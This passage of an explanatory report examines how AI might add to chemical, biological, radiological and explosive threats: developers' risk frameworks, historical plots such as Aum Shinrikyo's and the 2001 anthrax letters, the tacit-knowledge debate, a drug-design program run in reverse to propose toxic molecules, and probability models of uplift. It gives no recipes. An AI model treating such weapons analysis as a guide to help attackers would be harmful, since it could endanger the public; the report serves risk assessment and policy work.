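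Anthropic's framework for catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has no such clause. The versions in force in 2025 set thresholds for CBRN weapons and for AI systems that carry out AI research. Anthropic's list of other dangers it studied included cybersecurity, autonomous capabilities, child safety and election integrity, but not explosives. The company's public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026) records four new versions between February and May 2026, the last of which revised a threshold for making novel chemical or biological weapons. The log does not mention explosives.

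OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, draws a similar division. Its October 2025 usage policies forbid developing weapons and name both conventional weapons and CBRNE. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It places nuclear and radiological threats in a lower tier for further research and gives explosives no category. The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and almost no single bombing has come near that level.

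The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has thresholds for help with CBRN weapons but not with explosives. Google's guidelines for its Gemini app cover bombs under ordinary safety rules, which say the app should not produce guides to building weapons.

Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter lists four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess: CBRN threats, loss of control over AI, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other risks of a similar scale. A developer could therefore assess explosives too, but the code does not require it.

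| Policy | Explosives under catastrophic-risk rules? | Explosives under ordinary usage rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No threshold; the 2025 versions covered CBRN weapons | Yes, in the same clause as CBRN weapons |
| OpenAI | No; the tracked weapons are biological and chemical | Yes, through a ban that names CBRNE |
| Google DeepMind | No; the thresholds cover CBRN weapons | Yes, through Google's ban on guides to building weapons |
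| EU Code of Practice | Not on the list of four risks; a developer may add them | The code sets no rules for users |

AI companies sometimes draw distinctions within CBRN, not just between CBRN and explosives. OpenAI treats biological and chemical threats more seriously than nuclear and radiological ones, and the most recent threshold change in Anthropic's log also concerns chemical and biological weapons. The companies rank threats by how much harm a model's advice could plausibly add, and a nuclear weapon requires material that a chatbot can't supply.

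### What the classification means for testing

A capability threshold commits a company to measure what a model can do, usually before release, and to add protections if the result is too high. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections* (2025) announced stricter safeguards for the model Claude Opus 4 and described the deployment measures as narrowly aimed at CBRN weapons. They were not supposed to make the model refuse questions outside a very small set of topics. This narrow focus spares chemists and miners many needless refusals, but it also means that questions about bombs did not, on that description, get the strictest protection.

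A usage policy works mainly through detection. Anthropic's enforcement team monitors for violations and can warn users, limit their access or close their accounts. Developers also train models to refuse such requests and may test whether the refusals hold. Refusal tests measure only how often a model declines to help. Measuring how much a person gains when the model does help takes an uplift test, which none of these frameworks specifically requires for explosives. There is correspondingly little public evidence about that gain, even though people planning explosions have already consulted chatbots, as a soldier did before the blast outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025.

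Whether the companies have their priorities right depends partly on how one weighs common harms against rare ones. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI advice led to 20 extra bombings a year, each killing five people, for a total of 100 deaths. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year that AI advice leads to a pandemic killing a million people has the same expected toll.

It still makes sense to handle explosives and biological threats differently, because an AI company can learn from the first few bombings and tighten its safeguards, but it cannot wait for a pandemic to find out that they were too weak. This justifies testing for biological threats first, but not leaving explosives untested, since people will already have died in any bombing the company learns from.

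Usage rules are least reliable for open-weight models, because the developer cannot enforce them on someone else's machine. A capability test could at least help the developer decide whether to publish the weights.

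## What has kept mass-casualty attacks by small groups rare?

Since 1990, people acting without a state behind them have plotted hundreds of attacks with CBRN materials, and very few of those plots have killed or injured as many as 100 people. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, has gathered the publicly known cases in its *Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) database*, which covers ideologically motivated attacks, failed attempts and plots that never reached an attack. The failures give some idea of where attackers get stuck.

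### The record since 1990

Gupta and colleagues tabulated part of this record to set thresholds for their test of an AI model. They counted only plots with an apparent intent to release a harmful agent. This excluded vague cases, such as a laptop holding information about pathogens with no other sign of a plot, and cases where someone had a weapon but apparently meant only to threaten with it.

| Class | Plots | Harmful agent used | 100 or more casualties |
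|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 | 214 (55%) | 11 (2.8%) |
| Biological | 89 | 23 (26%) | 0 |
| Radiological | 42 | 3 (7%) | 0 |

Four of the biological plots caused ten or more casualties, and one radiological case caused 50. Even among the 214 chemical plots that led to use, only about one in twenty caused 100 or more casualties. Some of those attackers tried to hurt a crowd and failed, but others may have hurt the one person they intended to, and the counts do not distinguish between these cases.

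The zero for biological attacks depends partly on when the database starts. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) describes 517 events from 1990 to 2017, which leaves out a 1984 attack in Oregon. Followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella, hoping to keep voters away from a local election. They made 751 people ill, and nobody died. Including that attack would make the biological figure one in 90.

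Eighty-nine plots are also too few to rule out a small chance of success. If each plot independently had a 3 per cent chance of causing 100 casualties, the probability that all 89 would fall short would be 0.97⁸⁹, or about 7 per cent, so a success rate much above 3 per cent is unlikely. With a 1 per cent chance each, the probability would be about 41 per cent. The record is therefore consistent with a success rate of either 1 per cent or zero, and the difference matters a great deal if a single success could start a pandemic.

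START has since extended the data. *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal* (Binder, 2025) reports 593 events between 1990 and 2024, including 284 attacks or attempted attacks. The harmful agents killed at least 546 people in those 35 years, roughly as many as one truck bombing killed in Mogadishu in 2017. Events have become less frequent since about 2000, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten.

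Mass-casualty attacks by small groups have been rarer than many experts expected. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that several senior public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause a mass-casualty event with a CBRN weapon within five or ten years.

The true toll is probably higher than the database shows. START uses only public sources, which don't show how many people the harmful agent killed in 28 of the attacks. Governments may also have stopped plots without announcing them. The US government stopped funding the project in 2024, so future gaps could be larger (Arnold and Mauroni, 2026, *Possible Is Not Plausible*).

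Ordinary crime is mostly missing too. START has begun a separate database of criminal cases, and its first 71 events, mostly between 2014 and 2023, caused at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. Some of the offenders caused large numbers of casualties through ignorance or indifference. START's records of individual attackers, which go back to 1932, include twelve people whose plots each killed five or more, killing 203 people in total. All twelve had criminal motives, and Binder knows of only one with an advanced education. Killing a dozen people with poison evidently does not require scientific training, so any protection that comes from the need for expertise must apply mainly to larger attacks.

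### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo came closer than any other private group to having the resources of a small state programme. It grew out of a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s, and its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that his followers should hasten the end of the world. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and offices in three other countries, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a physician.

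Much of what outsiders know about the cult's weapons programmes comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which drew on interviews with members, some of them on death row. Between 1990 and 1993 the cult tried repeatedly to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, including members who accidentally exposed themselves. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a harmful microbe, but argues that several other obstacles would have stopped it even if it had.

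The police did not hinder the cult. When neighbours complained in 1993 about a foul smell from one of its buildings, officers collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the cult's best-known attack, in 1995.

On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. They acted in a hurry because their leaders expected a police raid. Thirteen people died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Many of those who went to hospital had no clear signs of poisoning. The toll was terrible, but very small for a group that had set out to bring about the apocalypse and had attacked crowded trains.

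Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said at the launch of the study's first edition that the cult got further with chemicals because growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas an appropriately trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The head of the cult's biological programme had studied viruses and lacked practical experience with bacteria.

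Bleek finds the case reassuring because biological attacks are harder than many public warnings imply, but worrying because Aum failed partly through its own bungling and a more careful group might succeed. The cult also kept going after each failure and switched weapons until one worked. A low success rate per attempt gives less protection against a group that keeps trying than against one that gives up.

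### The anthrax letters of 2001

A few weeks after the 11 September 2001 attacks, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Chin notes that, according to investigators, the sender had access to highly sophisticated laboratory equipment and the knowledge to produce very pure spores.

The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, sent the anthrax letters and acted alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so the case never went to trial. In 2011 a committee of the National Academies found that the scientific evidence by itself could not establish where the spores came from. The FBI's conclusion also rests on circumstantial evidence, such as his working hours and behaviour.

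If the FBI was right, one trained person with authorised access harmed more people with a biological weapon than a cult with 10,000 members and millions of dollars did. Controls on dangerous microbes do little to stop someone whose job is to work with those microbes. Binder also finds that sophisticated biological plots are extremely rare and that the only known cases are crimes involving insiders.

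The low death toll from the anthrax letters is limited evidence of how hard such an attack is. The letters warned their readers about anthrax, and some advised them to take penicillin, which suggests that the sender was not trying to kill as many people as possible.

### The barriers

Most violent groups do not want to kill indiscriminately on a huge scale. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* argues that groups with close ties to a local population depend on it for recruits, money and legitimacy, and would risk losing all three through such an attack. This restraint is weaker for an apocalyptic cult or a loner with no supporters to lose.

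Attackers who do want many victims usually have easier weapons available. Binder counts 32 CBRN plots that the plotters themselves abandoned, and in at least 12 of these cases the plotters then planned a conventional attack. A British couple, for example, began with ricin in 2016 and then turned to a bomb. The true number of switches may be much higher, because a successful bomber has little reason to mention an earlier idea.

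Controls on materials matter most for nuclear and radiological weapons. Gupta and colleagues cite a database of 23 known thefts or insider transfers of the most dangerous nuclear materials, and the authorities recovered the material in 19 of them. The real recovery rate may be lower, because the database cannot include thefts that nobody noticed. Controls matter much less for ricin, since castor beans are easy to find. Yet none of the more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s caused mass casualties, according to an Indian defence institute cited in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026). The perpetrators had the raw material but generally made only crude preparations.

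Scale-up means going from a small sample to a quantity that can hurt many people, which includes keeping the harmful agent intact and delivering it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, points out that each stage needs different skills and gives the material another chance to spoil. Even the American and Soviet programmes sometimes failed to overcome contamination.

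Secrecy makes mass-casualty attacks harder to prepare. People who hide their work cannot ask colleagues for help or test a weapon openly. Aum also avoided the usual scientific suppliers because it feared the police could trace a purchase. When police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land deal in 1990, the cult assumed a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities.

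AI could weaken this barrier even if it taught people little science. Alexe notes that security services have traditionally looked for unusual purchases, suspicious laboratories and the movements of trained people. Someone who asks a chatbot instead of a specialist leaves fewer of these signs, especially if the model runs on their own computer.

A small team may lack some of the necessary skills, while every extra recruit is another person who could quarrel, leave or go to the police. In 1989, Aum's leaders killed a member who wanted to leave. About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the attacks, and their shared crimes made it harder for any of them to leave. Few groups can stay together like that for years.

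Several of these barriers weaken when a group controls territory. At least 122 of the 284 attacks in START's data, or 43 per cent, took place during an insurgency, and Islamic State was responsible for a surge between 2014 and 2017. Insurgents often have more money and a more stable base than terrorist cells. Their attacks were overwhelmingly chemical, though, and Binder found very little evidence that insurgents had seriously pursued biological or radiological weapons.

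An attacker has to get past every barrier that applies, so removing one may change little if the others remain. AI advice most directly affects the knowledge barrier, and specialists disagree about how much of the necessary knowledge AI can pass on.

### How much does hands-on skill matter?

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. An experienced microbiologist may notice that a culture looks wrong without being able to explain how they can tell. If tacit knowledge is a large part of making a biological weapon, a beginner will get stuck even with perfect written instructions.

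Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, argues that the need for hands-on expertise is a large part of why such attacks have been rare. Her main evidence comes from the Soviet Union. The Russian institute that designed an anthrax weapon sent samples and detailed protocols to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the staff there could not produce it until scientists from the original team came to work alongside them. Adapting the process to the new site then took three more years of testing.

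She distinguishes several kinds of tacit knowledge. Some belongs to individuals, who may not realise that they are doing something important. Some belongs to a team and tends to vanish when the team splits up. Organisations also have habits that help or hinder learning. A chatbot might pass on the laboratory tips that an expert can put into words, but in her view these are only a small part of what a weapons programme needs. A beginner also could not tell when the chatbot was wrong.

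Kathleen Vogel, a professor at Arizona State University, is similarly cautious. In *AI and bio threat assessments* she accepts that AI could contribute to biological weapons but considers the possibility "distant". She adds that analysts who use AI to look for secret programmes will miss the tacit knowledge involved, because it does not show up in data.

The argument predates chatbots. In the 2000s, biologists who wanted to turn their subject into a form of engineering promised to make it easier, and security officials worried that they would succeed. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* treats the idea that biology was rapidly becoming accessible to outsiders as one of several "myths" in this debate. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* describes the biologists' awkward position, since the more they succeeded in making biology easier, the more reason there was to fear misuse.

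*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), however, argues that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Brent and McKelvey questioned three AI models from 2024 about making a live poliovirus and report that the models gave accurate guidance. They also cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who did complex chemical work to build a bomb. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center similarly claims that AI tools can substitute for knowledge that once took decades of experience to acquire.

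Brent and McKelvey's evidence is weaker than their conclusion. Accurate instructions show that much of the knowledge can be written down, but the test did not show that a beginner could carry them out. The Norwegian example concerns chemistry, where Danzig thought written recipes helped most. The bomber, Anders Behring Breivik, had also advocated biological weapons in his manifesto, but Bleek found no evidence that he obtained any.

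Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence has limits too. The Soviet factories were trying to produce weapons for an army, and a small group might settle for something much cruder. Her claim that no single person can hold all the necessary knowledge also seems to conflict with the anthrax letters, if the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins acted alone. But Ivins had worked for decades in a laboratory full of other specialists, so he may have absorbed much of what a team knows.

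People with some scientific training may matter more than the complete beginners both sides tend to argue about. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that limited tacit knowledge and laboratory skill still hold back non-experts, while experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to bridge the gaps between disciplines. Aum's virologist, who struggled to work with bacteria, was such an expert.

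Nobody knows how common such people are among would-be attackers. START knows the education of only 148 of the 541 people in its records, and 54 of the 148 had done some postgraduate study. The share is probably lower in the whole group, since newspapers are more likely to mention a doctorate than the lack of one.

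## How does a useful AI capability become a hazard, and when does it lead to harm?

Would-be attackers have mostly lacked scientific knowledge and practical skill, and AI models can offer some help with both. A model that can help a doctoral student work out why an experiment failed could do the same for someone who intends violence. Specialists call knowledge or tools "dual use" when they serve both beneficial and harmful ends. That definition covers almost everything, including kitchen knives and chemistry textbooks, so in practice the label matters when the harmful use could do great damage and the knowledge or tool would contribute a lot to it.

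### A drug-discovery program with its goal reversed

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, uses AI to look for new medicines. According to Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022), conference organisers asked the company to speak about the dual-use risks of such software, and it explored those risks using its own program. The conference, held in Switzerland every two years, considers how new research in chemistry and biology might threaten national security.

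The program proposes new molecules, and other models predict how each one would act in the body. The researchers normally steer it towards useful medicines and away from poisons. For the conference they did the opposite, and it proposed about 40,000 molecules in under six hours.

The researchers made none of the molecules. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, overstates the result when it describes some of them as more deadly than known chemical weapons, because the company had only a computer's prediction of this. Such predictions can be wrong, and a molecule predicted to be lethal may be impractical to make or too unstable to use.

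Fabio Urbina, lead author of the paper that followed, found the exercise unsettling because it was so ordinary. The process "wasn't any different from something we had done before", he said in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The company did not need weapons software, because predicting toxicity is part of making safe drugs.

The same program has also helped in the search for COVID-19 treatments. It produced 200 designs from one promising compound, and researchers chose two to make and test, according to *Enhanced Antiviral Activity of Novel Umifenovir Derivatives against SARS-CoV-2*. Producing designs is quicker than the work that follows, in which chemists decide which few are worth making. The 40,000 toxic designs never went through that stage.

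*A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) criticized the paper, calling the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons "unreasonable" and adding that the world already has enough of them. This is a good argument about terrorists. Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin, which chemists had known about for decades, and developing a new molecule would have added another step that could fail. The argument is less convincing about governments, which have the chemists to develop a new poison and might want one with no antidote.

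King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented the paper as a "wake-up call" to drug-discovery companies. Many scientists do not think of their own work as dangerous. *Unmet Expectations*, a 2025 survey, asked life scientists how much harm carelessness in their own laboratory could cause, and 71 of 91 responses were none or a small amount. Most of those answers may well be right, but staff at a drug-design company would probably have given the same answer before trying the experiment.

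### What AI could add

How much uplift an AI system gives depends on what tools the person could have used instead. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical threats compares a model with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). A comparison with today's internet would usually show a smaller gain, partly because search results now include AI summaries.

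The same uplift can also look large or small depending on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, imagines a future AI system that teaches laboratory skills. The system raises the share of science graduates who could make a virus from about 1 per cent to 11 per cent, and the share of people with doctorates in laboratory biology who could do so from about 20 per cent to 40 per cent. The doctorate holders gain twice as many percentage points, but the graduates' chance of success rises elevenfold while the doctorate holders' only doubles.

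AI could help in at least five ways, and each has an everyday use.

**Gathering knowledge.** A language model can collect information from many sources and explain it at the reader's level. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, disagrees with sceptics who used to object that a search engine could find the same facts. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* he contrasts typing one question and getting everything put together with "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself".

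Experiments often fail, and the hard part is working out why. Students usually learn this from a supervisor, and a model that can diagnose a failure from a description could replace some of that teaching. If AI reduces the need for tacit knowledge at all, it would do so through this kind of troubleshooting. But wrong advice can make things worse, and the first randomised laboratory trial found no significant uplift for novices, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

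A model can help with planning by breaking a large task into stages, drawing up a schedule and pointing out what the user has forgotten. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) notes that this kind of help may raise the number of people capable of an attack, or the number of attempts each can make in a year, as well as the chance that an attempt works.

Scientists train biological design tools on data about molecules, proteins or genomes rather than ordinary text, and use them to predict or propose new ones. Some specialists worry more about these tools than about chatbots. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, thinks models such as Anthropic's Claude have had a fairly limited net effect on current biosecurity risk, but that this could change as biology models improve. The Greek news site Enikos relayed his comments from the New York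 Times in September 2026.

**Action by AI agents.** An AI agent connected to laboratory equipment can run experiments as well as suggest them. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 carried out 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of producing a particular protein by 40 per cent. Cheaper proteins are good for medicine, but an automated laboratory has fewer people in it, and until recently every experiment had a trained person behind it who could stop it. According to *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, these machines handle small quantities, which limits a chemical accident but may not limit a biological one, because microbes multiply. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* says there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on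 its own.

These kinds of help don't replace physical work. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* concludes that AI's usefulness to a weapons developer depends on the stage of the work, who is doing it and what they can already do. It adds that even a well-designed harmful agent needs repeated real-world testing.

### Novices, trained people and states

A novice has the most to learn from a model but is the least able to use that knowledge. A trained biologist or chemist may need help with only one unfamiliar part of a project. A state programme already has specialists, equipment and money, and might use AI to work faster or try something new.

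Filippa Lentzos, a specialist in science and security at King's College London and one of Urbina's co-authors, considers well-equipped organisations the more immediate worry. She told the Guardian in October 2026 that AI amplifies the expertise they already have but does not remove the need for it. The Romanian news site Digi24, which relayed her remarks, adds that novices would most likely concentrate on existing microbes and toxins, whereas highly trained teams might eventually try to design new ones.

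Richard Moulange, a biosecurity researcher, argued in an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin that the field has worried too much about novices and too little about mid-tier actors. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, criticise safety work for focusing on one scenario, a lone person making a pandemic virus, and neglecting states, organised groups and the other classes of weapon.

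This bias predates chatbots. According to *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, debates about dual use tend to assume that wrongdoers are outsiders, so governments try to keep dangerous knowledge and materials inside recognised laboratories. That approach misses threats from within official institutions. The FBI concluded that a US Army scientist sent the anthrax letters, and the Soviet and American governments ran weapons programmes of their own.

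Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives the main reason to worry about novices. People rarely have both the desire to commit mass murder and the skill to do it, but he fears that AI will supply the skill to those who have only the desire, and that there may be many of them. Whether he is right depends on how many such people exist and how much a model could help them, and nobody has good figures for either.

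### From hazard to harm

A hazard is something that can cause harm, whether or not it ever does. Chin applies this idea to AI, treating a model with CBRN capabilities as the hazard, the release of a harmful agent as the event, and the resulting deaths and injuries as the consequence. Millions of people can have such a model on their phones for years without an event occurring.

For deliberate misuse to end in harm, several things have to happen.

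- Someone must intend to hurt people. As the biosecurity researcher David Manheim told Transformer, most people don't want to commit terrorism and are busy with other things.
- That person must have access to a capable model, or to somebody who does.
- They must get useful answers in spite of the developer's safeguards, such as refusals and account bans.
- They must obtain materials and equipment. Martin Pačesa of the University of Zurich told the Guardian that any physics graduate could sketch a nuclear bomb, but would have nowhere to get the uranium.
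- They must then succeed at the practical work and the attack itself.

Developers have the most control over access. Anterola and colleagues represent access as a multiplier on expected harm, set at 1 for a model that anyone can use through a public service, below 1 for one that only vetted customers can use, and potentially above 1 for an open-weight model. Identical models can therefore carry very different risks. The multipliers are the researchers' assumptions, and nobody has measured how much vetting customers reduces misuse.

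Harm can occur without malicious intent. For example, a legitimate laboratory that uses AI to do more experiments with dangerous microbes could have more chances to release one by mistake.

### Multiplying the steps

A simple equation puts these conditions together:

expected harm = attempts × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) × consequences

"Attempts" is the number of serious tries in a year, and "consequences" is the average harm if one succeeds. Each p is the probability that the attacker completes one step, given that they have completed all the earlier ones. Anterola and colleagues use this form for both cyberattacks and biological attacks.

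Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has five steps and the attacker has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at each. The chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or 3.1 per cent. If two of the steps mainly require knowledge, and an AI model raises the chance of success at each of those to 80 per cent, the overall chance rises to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 8 per cent, which is 2.56 times as high.

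Now suppose one of the other three steps, perhaps obtaining a tightly controlled material, has only a 0.01 chance of success. AI help with the two knowledge steps still multiplies the overall chance by 2.56, but that chance is much smaller to begin with.

| | Chance of success without AI | Chance of success with AI | Increase | Expected casualties a year, for 10 attempts and 1,000 casualties per success |
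|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five steps at 0.5 | 3.1% | 8% | 4.9 points | 312 rising to 800 |
| One non-knowledge step at 0.01 | 0.06% | 0.16% | 0.1 points | 6 rising to 16 |

A headline that AI "more than doubles" the risk would be true of both rows. The difference in casualties is fifty-fold.

There is also a limit to how much knowledge alone can help. Even if the model made both knowledge steps certain, the total would only quadruple, because the other three steps would be as hard as before. By contrast, raising the hardest step from 0.01 to 0.1 would make success ten times as likely. If an AI system ever helped people get past a physical barrier, that would matter more than another improvement in its answers to exam questions.

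Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, used a chain of necessary steps like this one to ask whether many weak actors or a few powerful ones pose the greater biological risk. They assumed that the number of actors falls steeply as their power rises, and that more powerful actors do better at every step. When the chain is long, an attack is more likely to come from a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source. When the steps differ in difficulty, who can succeed depends mostly on the hardest one.

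The argument about novices and experts can be restated in these terms, again with invented numbers. Suppose a novice has a 0.05 chance of success at each of two knowledge steps and a 0.1 chance at each of the other three, for an overall chance of 1 in 400,000. If AI raises the chance at each knowledge step to 0.4, the overall chance becomes 1 in 6,250, a 64-fold improvement. An expert team with a 0.9 chance at each knowledge step and a 0.5 chance at each of the others starts with an overall chance of 10.1 per cent, which rises to 11.3 per cent if AI raises the 0.9 to 0.95. The expert team's chance grows by only about a tenth, but its gain in percentage points is about 73 times the novice's. In this example, AI help for novices would add more successful attacks than AI help for experts only if there were more than 73 novice attempts for each expert one. Lentzos and Amodei could both accept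 the arithmetic and still disagree, because they have different views of how many novices would try.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a model that designs proteins, could ease four of the seven steps in a biological attack. If each step had a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing all seven would be 0.8 per cent. If four of the steps became certain, it would rise to 12.5 per cent. But the paper claims only that ESM3 could make those steps easier, and a tool that makes a step easier rarely makes it certain.

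Righetti uses a more detailed model, with estimates of real quantities, to assess the risk that individuals or groups of up to five engineer a virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Without further AI help, he puts the chance at about 0.15 per cent a year, with a range of 0.02 to 1.4 per cent. If AI let an extra 10 per cent of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them draw up workable plans, he estimates that the chance would rise to about 1.0 per cent a year without new safeguards, with a range of 0.15 to 13 per cent. The ranges overlap, and the increase is a judgement based on case studies, expert opinion and forecasts. Righetti treats the AI abilities in this scenario as hypothetical.

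### What the chain leaves out

Multiplying the average chance of success at each step gives the wrong overall chance if the steps depend on each other. Suppose an attack takes five steps, and half of all groups are competent, with a 0.9 chance at each step, while the other half are incompetent, with a 0.1 chance. The average chance at each step is 0.5, so multiplying over five steps gives 3.1 per cent. But the competent groups succeed 59 per cent of the time, so the overall rate is about 30 per cent, nearly ten times as high. Anterola and colleagues deal with this by estimating the chance of success at each step only for attackers who have completed the earlier ones, and by making separate estimates for novices, semi-skilled people, expert teams and states.

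A chain also assumes that there is only one way past each step. If an attacker has two independent ways past a step, each with a 0.3 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.7), or 51 per cent. A model that counted only one of them would underestimate the risk. Many of Righetti's interviewees said that no single technical obstacle blocks every attempt, and they compared the obstacles to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. Removing several obstacles at once can raise the risk far more than removing one.

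AI may also increase the number of attempts. A person who now gives up on an idea as hopeless might try it after a few encouraging answers from a chatbot. If AI doubled the number of attempts as well as raising the chance of success 2.56-fold, the expected harm would rise about fivefold. Righetti assumes that AI doubles the tiny share of people without a doctorate in laboratory biology who would try to make a virus. Some people may also try more than once. With a 3.1 per cent chance each time, ten independent attempts have a 27 per cent chance of at least one success, and with 8 per cent the figure is 57 per cent. Real attackers might do better by learning from failures, or worse if the police notice the first one.

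AI could also increase the harm an attack causes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence, and argues that AI may raise all three at once, for instance by leaving officials less time to respond. A design tool used by experts might add only modestly to the number of attacks but make the worst of them much more damaging.

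The most serious weakness of such models is the lack of data on biological attacks. Analysts of cyberattacks can check their estimates against thousands of incidents, but Anterola and colleagues point out that nobody can do this for sophisticated biological attacks, because there have been effectively none in modern times. The numbers in a biological model are therefore organised guesses. They are still useful for finding out which guess affects the result most, and two specialists who disagree about the total can at least find out which step they disagree about.

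### Defensive uses

Most models of AI misuse count what attackers gain from AI but not what defenders gain. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a capable AI model would cause about $68 billion a year in extra damage from cyberattacks. If AI-assisted defenders prevented three-quarters of the harm from the most common attacks, the estimate would fall to about $31 billion. Both figures rest on rough assumptions, but the difference between them is larger than many of the effects people argue about.

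Defences can reduce any factor in the equation. For example, police might catch more plots early, suppliers might spot more suspicious orders, and doctors might save more victims. In the five-step example, AI help made success 2.56 times as likely. Reducing any one factor by 61 per cent, or any two by 37.5 per cent each, would cancel that increase.

AI can improve CBRN threat detection, decision-making and crisis response, according to Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026), in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*. Early detection is especially valuable against a contagious disease. If cases double every five days, noticing an outbreak ten days sooner means facing about a quarter as many new cases. After a nerve agent attack or a bombing, most deaths occur within minutes or hours, so AI-designed medicines would arrive too late,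 and most of AI's benefit would have to come from prevention and emergency care.

Developing vaccines and drugs takes more than knowledge. Computer screening for new antivirals produces many false positives, so chemists still have to make and test the candidates, though *Antiviral drug discovery and development* reports that an automated method made that work about ten times as efficient. Clinical trials, manufacturing and distribution follow, while an attacker doesn't have to wait for a regulator. But vaccine developers have proper laboratories, legal access to materials and colleagues they can consult openly. If their main obstacle is a lack of knowledge, AI may help them more than it helps someone working in secret. Their work is also valuable in years without an attack, because the same research helps treat natural diseases.

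Defensive research can create a hazard. In 2025, scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States trained an AI system to predict how powerful toxins from sea snails interact with human cells, which could help develop antidotes. According to Digi24, American officials grew concerned when Chinese researchers used the results to build a tool for designing new toxins. The Chinese researchers said they wanted only to develop medicines, which is plausible, since some drugs come from toxins.

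Restricting access is one way to keep the benefits while limiting misuse. A company can give vetted laboratories more help than it gives the public, but vetting tends to favour large, well-known institutions, and many good researchers work elsewhere. *HybridMolGen*, a 2026 paper on a drug-design system, acknowledges that its method could generate toxic compounds and promises compulsory toxicity filters. Its developers also worry that expensive computing will confine such tools to rich institutions, so they plan to release code that runs on modest hardware. But they can rely less on the filters as the code spreads.

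## What do studies show about AI and biological threats?

The chance that a biological attack succeeds depends partly on how much AI helps at each step, and researchers can measure some of that help. They have given models exams, asked people to plan attacks with and without a chatbot, and had beginners work in a laboratory for eight weeks. Models now outscore specialists on written questions about laboratory work. But in the laboratory, beginners who used models finished a demanding series of tasks no more often than beginners who had only the internet.

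### Alarming answers

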